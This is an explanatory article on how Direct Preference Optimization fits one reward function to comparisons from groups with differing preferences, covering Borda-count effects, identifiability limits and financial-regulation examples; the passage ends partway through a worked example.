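# Direct alignment when groups want different things: the limits of fitting one preference distribution, and the alternatives

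## How direct alignment learns from comparisons

Direct alignment is a way of training a language model to give the responses that people prefer. A developer shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which one each person picks, and trains the model to make responses like those more likely. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines direct alignment algorithms as those that pursue the same objective as the older method in its title, but without an intermediate reward model or reinforcement learning. The most prominent is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name.

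A stage like this is necessary because a language model first learns to predict text written by people of every skill level, and it picks up their errors along with their knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to recognise the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Developers can use comparisons to select among the behaviours a model has already acquired, and comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

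The comparisons usually come from many people, but DPO treats them as though a single set of preferences produced them all. The assumption enters at one step of the method's derivation.

### Comparisons, policies and β

A comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The prompt might be a question about moving savings into shares, the preferred response a warning about losses, and the rejected one a recommendation of a share fund. The label records which response was preferred, but not by how much or why.

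The policy, π(y | x), is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because these products are tiny, it is easier to work with their logarithms. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before alignment, normally already fine-tuned on example answers. Training penalises the policy for moving away from π_ref, and β (beta) sets the strength of this penalty, with a smaller β letting the policy move further. Without the penalty, the policy could move towards responses unlike those people compared, where estimates of their preferences are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

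### The derivation

Suppose that a reward function r(x, y) gives every response a number, higher for better responses. The objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from the trained policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the same responses of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy assigns more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

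This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by β and reverse its sign, so that maximising becomes minimising, and what remains is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β. The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), which would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, less log Z(x), and no choice of π changes Z(x). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

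π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The reward scales each response's probability under the reference policy up or down. Because β divides the reward, a small β magnifies differences in reward between responses.

The formula is hard to use as it stands, since Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving for the reward instead:

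r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Take two responses to the same prompt and subtract. The Z(x) term is the same for both and disappears, which leaves the difference in reward as a difference of log policy ratios:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log [ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ].

Up to this point no human choice has come in. The link to the data is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose: the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model needs only the difference in reward, which is exactly what the previous line supplies. Substituting it gives the chance of each label in terms of the policy alone, and DPO trains the policy to make the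 labels in the dataset as probable as possible. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The more the policy's implied rewards favor the rejected response, the larger the step. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on summaries without this weighting, the model degenerated into repeating a single word.

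### One comparison in numbers

Suppose the two responses to the savings question have these log probabilities before training and partway through it.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: warns of losses | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected: recommends a share fund | −38 | −41 | −3 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both changes are zero, the implied chance of the label is 50% and the loss is 0.693. At the later point, the changes differ by 5. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the implied difference in reward is 0.5, the chance of the label is 62% and the loss is 0.474. The policy has moved a long way to imply this modest preference. The reference policy made the fund recommendation about 55 times as likely as the warning, and the policy in training makes the warning 2.7 times as likely as the recommendation.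 At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the changes would need to differ by only 1 to imply the same 62%.

If 100 people compare this pair and 62 pick the warning, the dataset holds 62 labels in one direction and 38 in the other. The loss over all 100 labels is lowest when the implied chance of picking the warning is 62%, so these labels would not push the policy any further.

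### Where the single reward function enters

Two different populations could have cast those votes. In the first, all 100 people share one reward function under which the warning is slightly better, and the 38 contrary votes are noise. If everyone voted again, a different set of people would dissent. In the second, 62 people would nearly always choose the warning and 38 would nearly always choose the recommendation. DPO's loss is the same in both cases, but its derivation assumes the first.

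The assumption enters at the Bradley–Terry step, when the reward difference becomes the probability of a label. It does not enter earlier. The closed-form solution holds for any function r, including the average reward, meaning the mean of different people's rewards weighted by their share of the population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) repeats the derivation for people whose rewards differ, and it breaks down at just this point: the average difference in reward is no longer enough to write down the likelihood of the labels. With two kinds of people, a and b, in shares w_a and w_b, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers y₁ is

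w_a · σ( r_a(x, y₁) − r_a(x, y₂) ) + w_b · σ( r_b(x, y₁) − r_b(x, y₂) ).

DPO replaces the average of σ across people with σ of a single reward difference. Because σ is nonlinear, that difference need not equal the difference in average reward. The reward r in the Bradley–Terry step depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the person. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this in describing the procedure they start from, writing that the preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model".

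That procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it makes the same assumption. In its usual form, a developer first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, with the loss −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it, under the same penalty for leaving the reference policy. The reward model's loss again comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with one r for everybody. DPO's loss is the same expression after the change of variables. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this change loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response some probability. A policy can then represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither people's choices nor the best policy.

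Switching from DPO to RLHF with one reward model does not solve the problem, because neither method can represent two people who want different things from the same prompt. The two methods can still behave differently in practice, since RLHF samples new responses during training and ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset.

### Where developers use it now

Several model reports from 2026 include a DPO stage, often in an online form in which the pairs come from the model as it trains. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on Mistral's family of small open-weight models, describes sampling two responses to each prompt from the current policy and ranking them with a reward model. This is the last training stage for both the instruction-following and the reasoning models. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same procedure. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a DPO-style stage on chosen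 and rejected responses after supervised fine-tuning.

The Ministral and Phoenix teams have reintroduced a reward model, but they use it to label pairs, and no reinforcement learning step maximises its score. Both replace the hard label with the reward model's estimate of the chance that a response wins, so a pair at 55% affects the policy only weakly. The loss does not distinguish between two responses of nearly equal quality and two that annotators split over, since either case could produce a figure of 55%.

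Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a fully open Swiss model family, give the most detail on where the labels come from. For the fixed dataset behind their larger model, they generated responses with 24 models and had another language model score each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the four scores and took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest as rejected, which left them with 245,898 pairs. The online stage uses a smaller judge and only the helpfulness score.

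When one judge labels every comparison using one rubric, a single reward function describes reasonably well how the labels arose. It may still poorly represent the preferences of the people who will use the model, and DPO cannot recover disagreements that are missing from the labels.

Xu and colleagues used β = 25 for the fixed dataset and β = 0.1 online, but these values are on different scales. The loss used with the fixed dataset divides log probabilities by the length of the response, so for a response of 250 tokens, β = 25 gives the same penalty as β = 0.1 in the ordinary loss.

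### The complaint, and two ways of dividing people

In their poster *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues at Stony Brook University and Bloomberg object that current direct methods are "limited to a single distribution of human expectations", and so fail to capture differences such as those between regulatory standards or investor types. The poster appears in the programme of Columbia University's *11th Annual Bloomberg-Columbia Machine Learning in Finance Conference 2025* (25 September 2025), which probably explains the choice of examples.

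The technical part of the complaint is sound but not new. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that conventional DPO assumes uniform preferences among annotators and can bias the model towards the majority. The financial part is a suggestion, since neither of the tests by Bohne and colleagues used the judgments of regulators or investors. They tested their remedy, a mixture of several policies, on film reviews and on general text generation, with GPT-4 standing in for four types of user in the second test.

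The phrase "single distribution" is also a little loose, because any set of comparisons has a single distribution of labels, however mixed the people who provided them. DPO further assumes that one reward function explains that distribution. The full paper, *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, is more exact. In it, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) attribute "a single latent reward function" to the classical Bradley–Terry model and separately criticize DPO for relying on one policy. Their own model includes DPO as the special case with one reward function and one policy.

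Regulatory standards and investor types also divide people in different ways. From here on, a group is a set of people who share an observable attribute, such as the jurisdiction they work in or the client category in a bank's files. A type is a set of people who share a reward function, whether or not anyone can tell who they are. A firm knows which regulator supervises each of its reviewers, but it may know that two clients are retail investors without knowing that only one of them would accept a bad year for a higher return. A group can include several types, each of which may also appear in many other groups.

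If the group is known, a developer can put it in the prompt without changing the method. Then r(x, y) can take different values for reviewers under different regulators even though there is only one r. The single reward function now assumes only that people within each group share the same preferences, which may be close enough to the truth. If the type is hidden, the developer has nothing to put in the prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory and machine learning, discusses this case as unobserved heterogeneity. This is the case of pooled data, in which comparisons from several groups or types are mixed with no record of who made them.

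## What a single fit does to groups that disagree

Suppose a bank asks its clients to compare two answers to a question about investing a modest inheritance. Answer A recommends a deposit account and answer B recommends a share fund. Of the clients, 60% are cautious and prefer A with probability 0.9. The other 40% seek growth and prefer A with probability 0.1. The bank does not record which type each client is.

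The pooled rate for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. DPO fits the reward difference that would produce this rate, log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives A with probability σ(0.32/β), which is about 96% at β = 0.1. Growth investors, who would pick B 90% of the time, get it about 4% of the time.

A 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2, so the true differences are +2.2 for the cautious investors and −2.2 for the others. The fitted difference of 0.32 implies a mild preference for A, which no investor in this example has, and a small β then makes the model choose A almost every time.

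| Cautious share | Pooled rate for A | Fitted difference | A's probability at β = 0.5 | A's probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 58% | 83% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 66% | 96% |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 79% | 99.9% |

When the two types are equally common, the fitted difference from their labels is zero and training leaves the policy unchanged, even though almost every investor has a strong preference. A reference policy that gave B nine times in ten would still do so after training.

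Some developers make the imbalance worse before training begins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard the split as noise. In the bank's data, this would turn a 58% majority into 100%.

Fitting the average reward would not help the growth investors either. The average difference is 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44, slightly more than DPO's 0.32, and the policy would give A about 99% of the time. They lose because everybody gets the same policy. But DPO can also choose a policy with a lower average reward than another single policy would have, because pooled rates do not fully reflect how strongly people feel. A large, mild majority can therefore outweigh a small minority with much more at stake. A separate problem is that one reward function often cannot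 reproduce the pooled rates.

### Why a mixture does not fit

With only two answers, some reward difference always matches the pooled rate, so the misfit appears only when there is a third. Suppose answer C recommends a fund of small technology companies, which is riskier than B, and that cautious investors prefer B to C with probability 0.9 and growth investors with probability 0.1. The two types then rank the three answers in opposite orders, with a reward difference of 2.2 between each answer and the next.

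| Comparison | Cautious (60%) | Growth (40%) | Pooled rate | Best single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 10% | 58% | 56% |
| B over C | 90% | 10% | 58% | 56% |
| A over C | 99% | 1% | 60% | 62% |

In a Bradley–Terry model, reward differences add, so odds multiply. If the odds are 1.38 to 1 for A over B and the same for B over C, they must be 1.91 to 1 for A over C, or 66%. The pooled rate is only 60%, and it could hardly go higher however extreme C became, because 40% of investors would still want C. The mixture therefore does not follow the Bradley–Terry model, even though each type of investor follows it exactly.

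*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al.) gives a general test of whether preferences are consistent with a single Bradley–Terry model. For any three responses A, B and C, such a model requires that P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) equal P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C). The two products generally differ when the preferences come from a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

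The last column of the table shows the best fit one reward function can achieve if the bank collects equally many comparisons of each pair, and every figure in it is wrong. More labels would give more precise estimates of the pooled rates of 58% and 60%, but the fit would still converge to 56% and 62%, because the error comes from the form of the model rather than the size of the sample.

The fit also depends on which pairs the bank asks people to compare. If it never asked anyone to compare A with C, one reward function could match the other two rows perfectly and would imply 66% for the missing one. If the population truly followed a Bradley–Terry model, the choice of pairs would not affect the fit in the long run. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this independence fragile because it rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

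### The Borda count

The fit gets every individual rate wrong, but it preserves each answer's average rate of winning. In the table, answer A's fitted chances of beating the other two answers are 56% and 62%, while the pooled rates are 58% and 60%. Both pairs average 59%. The fitted and pooled averages also match for B and C.

That average is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who based a voting rule on it in the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues adapted the proof to DPO.

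The proof needs only the condition for a minimum of the loss. At the minimum, a small change to the reward of any one response makes no difference to the loss, and working out the derivative shows that this happens exactly when

average over y′ of σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = average over y′ of the pooled rate for y over y′.

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted reward. For DPO, the fitted reward is β times the log policy ratio, so the Borda count ranks responses by how much training raises their probability relative to the reference policy. A response that was very unlikely under the reference policy can have the highest Borda count and still be rare after training.

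The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, although those authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Siththaranjan and colleagues added its application to hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instruction the annotator received, when a developer mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

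The Borda count result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every response its own reward, but real models score all responses with the same parameters. For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Ge and colleagues constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another, yet the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order. Halpern and colleagues say no standard voting rule fails this way. The Borda ranking is therefore the target of training, but a particular model may not reproduce it.

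### What the count leaves out

A win rate reflects how strongly people feel only up to a point, because once a person would almost always choose the same response, caring more about it no longer changes the labels. A reward difference of 2.2 gives a win rate of 90%, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives practically 100%.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 90% of people slightly favour a response that the remaining 10% find offensive. The majority give that response a reward of 1 and the minority give it −10, while both groups give the alternative 0.5. The offensive response therefore has an average reward of −0.1, which is lower than the alternative's. But the majority prefer it 62% of the time, so it is preferred in 56% of comparisons across the whole population. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often,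 DPO would give the offensive response about 92% of the time, whereas the policy that maximises average reward would give it less than 1% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a gentler, hypothetical version. A company trains an assistant for students applying to college, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but some of the others never find out how they could afford college. This could happen with an ordinary dataset and no mistakes by the annotators.

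The count can also favour answers that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives another example, in which three equally common types read summaries of different lengths. Two types have strong, opposite tastes, and the third slightly prefers a medium length.

| Summary | Wants long | Wants short | Slightly prefers medium | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
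| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The average reward puts the medium summary last, but the pooled preferences put it first. Those who want long summaries prefer medium to short with probability σ(1) = 0.731, those who want short ones with probability σ(−3) = 0.047, and the rest with probability 0.731, so medium beats short at a mean rate of 0.503. By symmetry, medium also beats long at 0.503, while short and long tie at 0.5. Medium comes first because both the long and short camps rank it second, so each prefers it to the other's favourite.

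This is a very narrow win. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives the three lengths equally often, DPO would give medium 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. The bigger problem is that the model fails to learn to avoid medium, which the policy that maximises average reward would give only 2% of the time. Doubling every reward in the table leaves medium last on average reward, by a wider margin, but raises its pooled rate to 0.588, and DPO then gives it 95% of the time. Stronger feelings make each person's choices more predictable, so the pooled rate depends more on how many people are on each side than on how much they care.

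Such small margins are also easy to manipulate. The people who want long summaries choose long over medium 95% of the time. If they instead claimed to always choose long over both medium and short, the long summary would move into first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

A medium summary may be a good or bad outcome, depending on what the single policy is for. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. For a notice that goes to everyone, an answer that few people object to may be the right one. The usual criticism of the Borda count is that it selects bland answers over distinctive ones.

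Shirali and colleagues defend the average reward because comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an additive constant. Adding 5 to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices, but it could change which response is best for the worst-off type. A weighted sum avoids this problem, and weighting each person equally is the obvious choice, though they acknowledge that the weights are a matter of policy. Another difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry model measures rewards by how consistently people choose. Someone who always picks the same answer counts as caring deeply, even if they are merely decisive.

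### Rankings that depend on the sample

The alternatives in the Borda count come from the dataset, so changing the dataset can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues show this with two types of equal size.

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

In a direct comparison, y₂ narrowly beats y₁, with 50.2% of the votes. Against y₃, y₁ wins 57.5% and y₂ only 52.0%. Type 1 usually prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 2 does not strongly prefer y₃, whereas y₂ gets almost all of one type's votes against y₃ and almost none of the other's. Comparisons with y₃ therefore raise y₁ relative to y₂. If y₁ and y₂ are sampled equally often, y₂ ranks first when y₃ makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, and y₁ ranks first when y₃ makes up more.

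At that point the two responses are nearly tied, so a developer would hardly notice the flip. The gap is larger when all three appear equally often. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, DPO would then give y₁ about twice as often as y₂, while the policy that maximises average reward would give y₂ about 150 times as often as y₁. More erratic annotators would improve the result. If the same people chose as though every reward difference were half as large, y₂ would come first under equal sampling. The logistic function is closer to a straight line for small differences, so the pooled rates would follow the average reward more closely.

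In this example, y₂ beats each of the others head to head but still loses. Voting theorists call a method Condorcet consistent if it always elects the option that beats every other head to head, when there is one. *Differential Voting* (2026), which compares training losses as voting rules, reports that the Bradley–Terry loss systematically violates this condition when preferences differ, and that some other losses satisfy it.

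Chen and colleagues prove that Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method closely related to DPO, keeps the order under any sampling if the pooled preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever a ranks above b and b above c, the share preferring a to c is at least as large as the share preferring a to b and the share preferring b to c. IPO and DPO both rank by the Borda count, so the guarantee also covers DPO in the ideal case. The y₁, y₂, y₃ example doesn't meet the condition, because 52.0% prefer y₂ to y₃, fewer than the 57.5% who prefer y₁ to y₃. The summaries do meet it, so no change in sampling would change the medium summary's rank. A developer with enough votes on each pair can check the condition without knowing who voted, but it shows only that the ranking is stable, and a stable ranking may still disagree with the average reward.

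This sensitivity is a bigger problem for language models than for elections, where somebody fixes the list of candidates. Candidate responses usually come from a model, and many are paraphrases of one another. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues report that three of them proved the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates. If a model happened to phrase y₃ in a dozen ways, y₁ would get the same help a dozen times.

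In online DPO, the policy generates its own training pairs and so affects its own Borda count. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of this training, mainly for IPO, with similar behaviour for DPO. When updates are aggressive and most pairs come from the current policy, training can oscillate if the pooled preferences form a cycle, with majorities preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Such cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. With strongly transitive preferences, the policy can instead collapse onto a few responses. They also find settings that guarantee convergence, so these risks can be managed without giving up online training.

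### How often it matters

The examples so far use invented rewards. To see how often real opinions produce such reversals, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions with at least three options from 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. They treated respondents of each political leaning as a type. For each question, they looked for the smallest change from sampling all options equally that would alter the Borda ranking.

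The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and in 136 of them (9% of the total) the top choice changed too. In half the cases where the ranking could change, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move, was enough. With four options at 25% each, moving 23 percentage points from one option to another is a shift of 0.23 and leaves the first option at 2%. That is a sizable shift for a carefully balanced survey, but the candidate responses a language model samples from itself could easily be that lopsided.

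In response to one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count under equal sampling put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it only second or third. The average reward put "not at all likely" first. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda count's top answer.

The 306 questions are those where a search for the most effective change found that a reversal was possible. For the other 1,213, no reweighting that kept every option in the sample would have changed the ranking. The paper's appendix reports that the Borda count and the average reward agreed on most questions, and suggests that this was because the groups often gave similar answers.

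Nobody in these surveys compared pairs of responses, either. Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's rewards from the share of its members who chose each option, assuming that the share is proportional to the exponential of the reward, and calculated the pairwise rates from those estimates. If 60% of a party's supporters pick one option, the calculation treats all the supporters as sharing one reward function and the other 40% of choices as noise, which repeats the single-fit assumption within each party. The survey options also described the respondents' own plans and opinions, and choosing among those is a different task from choosing the better of two answers by an assistant. The analysis is good evidence that reversals do not require contrived preferences, but weaker evidence about how often they occur in alignment data.

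In another test, the same team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on the preferences of simulated people. They relabelled 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, with votes from three equally common types of people who wanted long, short or mid-length text. DPO's implied rewards agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of the test pairs. When the team trained instead on labels that all three types agreed on, with a loss designed for such labels, agreement rose to 71.7%, so most of the errors remained even without disagreement in the labels. A reward model trained on the original mixed labels reached 89.6%, so in this test the choice between DPO and a reward model mattered far more than the disagreement.

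### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal the average reward

No loss can recover the average reward, rather than the Borda count, from the same comparisons, because populations with quite different average rewards can produce identical labels. Here are three populations that each prefer A to B at a pooled rate of 58%.

| Population | Reward of A minus reward of B | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
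| Everyone agrees | 0.32 for all | +0.32 |
| The bank's investors | +2.2 for 60%, −2.2 for 40% | +0.44 |
| A minority with much at stake | +3.4 for 60%, −10 for 40% | −1.96 |

The best single answer in the last row is B. The labels are the same in all three rows, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for all three populations. The bank would see 58% however many people it asked.

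Collecting more responses per prompt does not solve the problem. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any number of responses, extending results by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. In one argument, they start with any population whose average reward ranks the responses in some order. They multiply everyone's rewards by 100, then add indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total. The two changes cancel out, so the average reward stays the same, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. With a larger multiplier and more indifferent people to match, that share can get as close to 100% as one likes. A method that could recover the average reward would have to recover the original order, whatever it was, from data that look like pure chance.

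The proof covers extreme populations, and real ones may be less so. A developer who assumes limits on how strongly people feel can bound how much average reward a policy could lose. Information about the annotators helps more, and even knowing that the same person made two of the comparisons is useful. The types can be as hard to identify as their average. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that choices between two responses are not enough to identify the types.

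### When one fit does little harm

The reversals above happen only when people rank the responses in different orders. If all types agree on the order and differ only in how strongly they feel, the Borda count gives that order regardless of the sampling. For every type, a response that everyone ranks higher is more likely to win against any given alternative, so its average win probability is also higher.

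The size of the fitted difference will still be wrong. Suppose half of investors prefer A to B by 4.4 and the other half by 0.4. Together they choose A 79% of the time, which gives a fitted difference of 1.34, though the average is 2.4. Training therefore moves the policy less than it should, as if β were larger. At β = 0.1 the error would not be noticeable, because the policy gives A practically every time with either figure.

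Disagreement on a few prompts also does limited damage overall. The Borda count is calculated separately for each prompt, and people who disagree about risky investments may want the same answer to a question about opening an account. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so some of the effect may spread, but if a bank's clients disagree on 2% of prompts, most of its training data is free of the problem. The bank should still check which prompts those are. In the college example, the students disagreed about only one topic, but for the low-income students that topic determined whether they could afford to go.

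## Which differences are rules and which are preferences: regulators and investors

Once a bank has found the prompts that divide its reviewers or clients, it needs to know why they disagree. Two reviewers may choose different answers because their regulators require different things, because they have different preferences, or because one of them misread the question. The label looks the same in each case, so a developer can mistake a legal requirement for a preference and let a majority of reviewers override it, or mistake a minority's preference for an error and discard it.

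### Sorting a disagreement

A useful test is to ask what would have to change for the other answer to become the right one. If a regulator would have to rewrite its text, the disagreement is about a rule. If people would have to want something else, it is about taste. If a reviewer would only have to look again, it is a labelling error. For a contested pair of answers A and B, a developer can apply the test in four steps:

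1. Ask a lawyer or compliance officer, for each group, whether a binding text settles the pair on the facts in the prompt. The text may allow only A, only B, both or neither. If it allows neither, drop the pair for that group, because the votes would show only which breach people mind less.
2. If the text allows one answer, use that answer for the group and count contrary votes as errors. If many trained reviewers vote the other way, ask the lawyer to check the reading.
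3. If the text allows both, show the same people the same pair again some weeks later.
4. If they repeat their choices, give them the facts and definitions they may have missed. A choice that survives this is a taste.

The third step works because people repeat their answers more consistently when they disagree out of taste than when the disagreement is noise. In the earlier 62 to 38 split over the warning about losses, a person's two labels would match only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²) if the minority votes were noise, and almost every time if they were taste. Some people will remember their first answer, which makes noise look a little more like taste.

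The fourth step is there because people can repeat a mistake. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked 64 people to play investors from written profiles while a chatbot interviewed them about their preferences. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares, or cyclical companies with non-cyclical ones. A person with that misunderstanding would give the same wrong label every time.

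Because the researchers had written the profiles, they could also count the errors. A human expert recovered 85% of the preferences, though from only nine interviews, and the chatbot recovered 70%. The chatbot's score was 82% for the conservative investor and 78% for the growth investor, but only 53% for the risk-taking one, where guessing would have given 50%. Confused participants and details the chatbot made up both contributed to the low score. Anyone reading the resulting records would think that risk-takers had mixed views, even though they had all played the same profile.

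### What three regulators require before a recommendation

Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments, requires a firm that gives investment advice to obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). A supplementary regulation forbids the firm to recommend anything without this information.

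A reform called the Retail Investment Strategy will amend these rules. It will require firms to base suitability assessments on "proportionate and necessary" information, according to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*. National ambassadors approved the final text on 5 June 2026, but the European Parliament still had to confirm it (Roux, 2026, *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*). ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, expected the new rules to apply towards the end of 2028 at the earliest, so a model in use in 2026 has to meet the existing rules.

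In the US, brokers and dealers must follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest, while investment advisers have a separate fiduciary duty. The regulation requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*). A broker can do so only by meeting four narrower obligations, on care, disclosure, conflicts of interest and compliance, according to *Regulatory Notice 23-20* from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

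The SEC's (2022) wording of the care obligation includes two tests. A broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation could be in the best interest of "at least some retail customers", and that it is in the best interest of the particular customer, given their investment profile. The profile covers age, other investments, finances, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. An answer that wins a pooled vote will often pass the first test, since most people liked it, but the vote doesn't show whether it passes the second.

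The UK has two regimes. For full advice, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules follow the MiFID II model, under which the firm assesses the individual and may not make a personal recommendation without the information it needs. Since 6 April 2026, firms have also been able to offer targeted support, according to Pension Policy International's *Nearly half of UK adults expect to use targeted support* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions* explains that targeted support lets an authorised firm make recommendations to groups of consumers with similar characteristics, without assessing each person's suitability.

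Firms offering targeted support must still follow the FCA's product governance rules and its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They also need reasonable grounds to think the support will leave the client in a better position than no support, according to Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025). The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* records that its board finalised the targeted support rules on 26 February 2026 with only minor changes.

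| Regime | Whom the recommendation must suit | If the firm knows little about the individual |
|---|---|---|
| EU investment advice | The individual client | It may not recommend |
| US broker's recommendation | At least some retail customers, and this one in particular | It will struggle to show a reasonable basis |
| UK full advice | The individual client | It may not recommend |
| UK targeted support | A group with similar characteristics | It may recommend if it can place the person in the group |

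These regimes differ in how much averaging they allow. Targeted support allows one answer for a whole group, and that answer is compared with no help at all rather than with the best possible advice. Because the UK has two regimes, a reviewer's regulator does not determine which rule applies, so a developer should record the service as well as the jurisdiction.

### A pair that two regimes rank differently

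Suppose a user writes: "I'm 45, I have 40,000 in a savings account, no debts except my mortgage, and I won't need the money for ten years. What should I do with it?" Answer A asks about income, dependants, past investments and how much the user could afford to lose, and recommends nothing yet. Answer B suggests that people in similar circumstances could be better off with part of the money in a particular diversified fund, and adds that this suggestion is not based on a full review of the user's finances.

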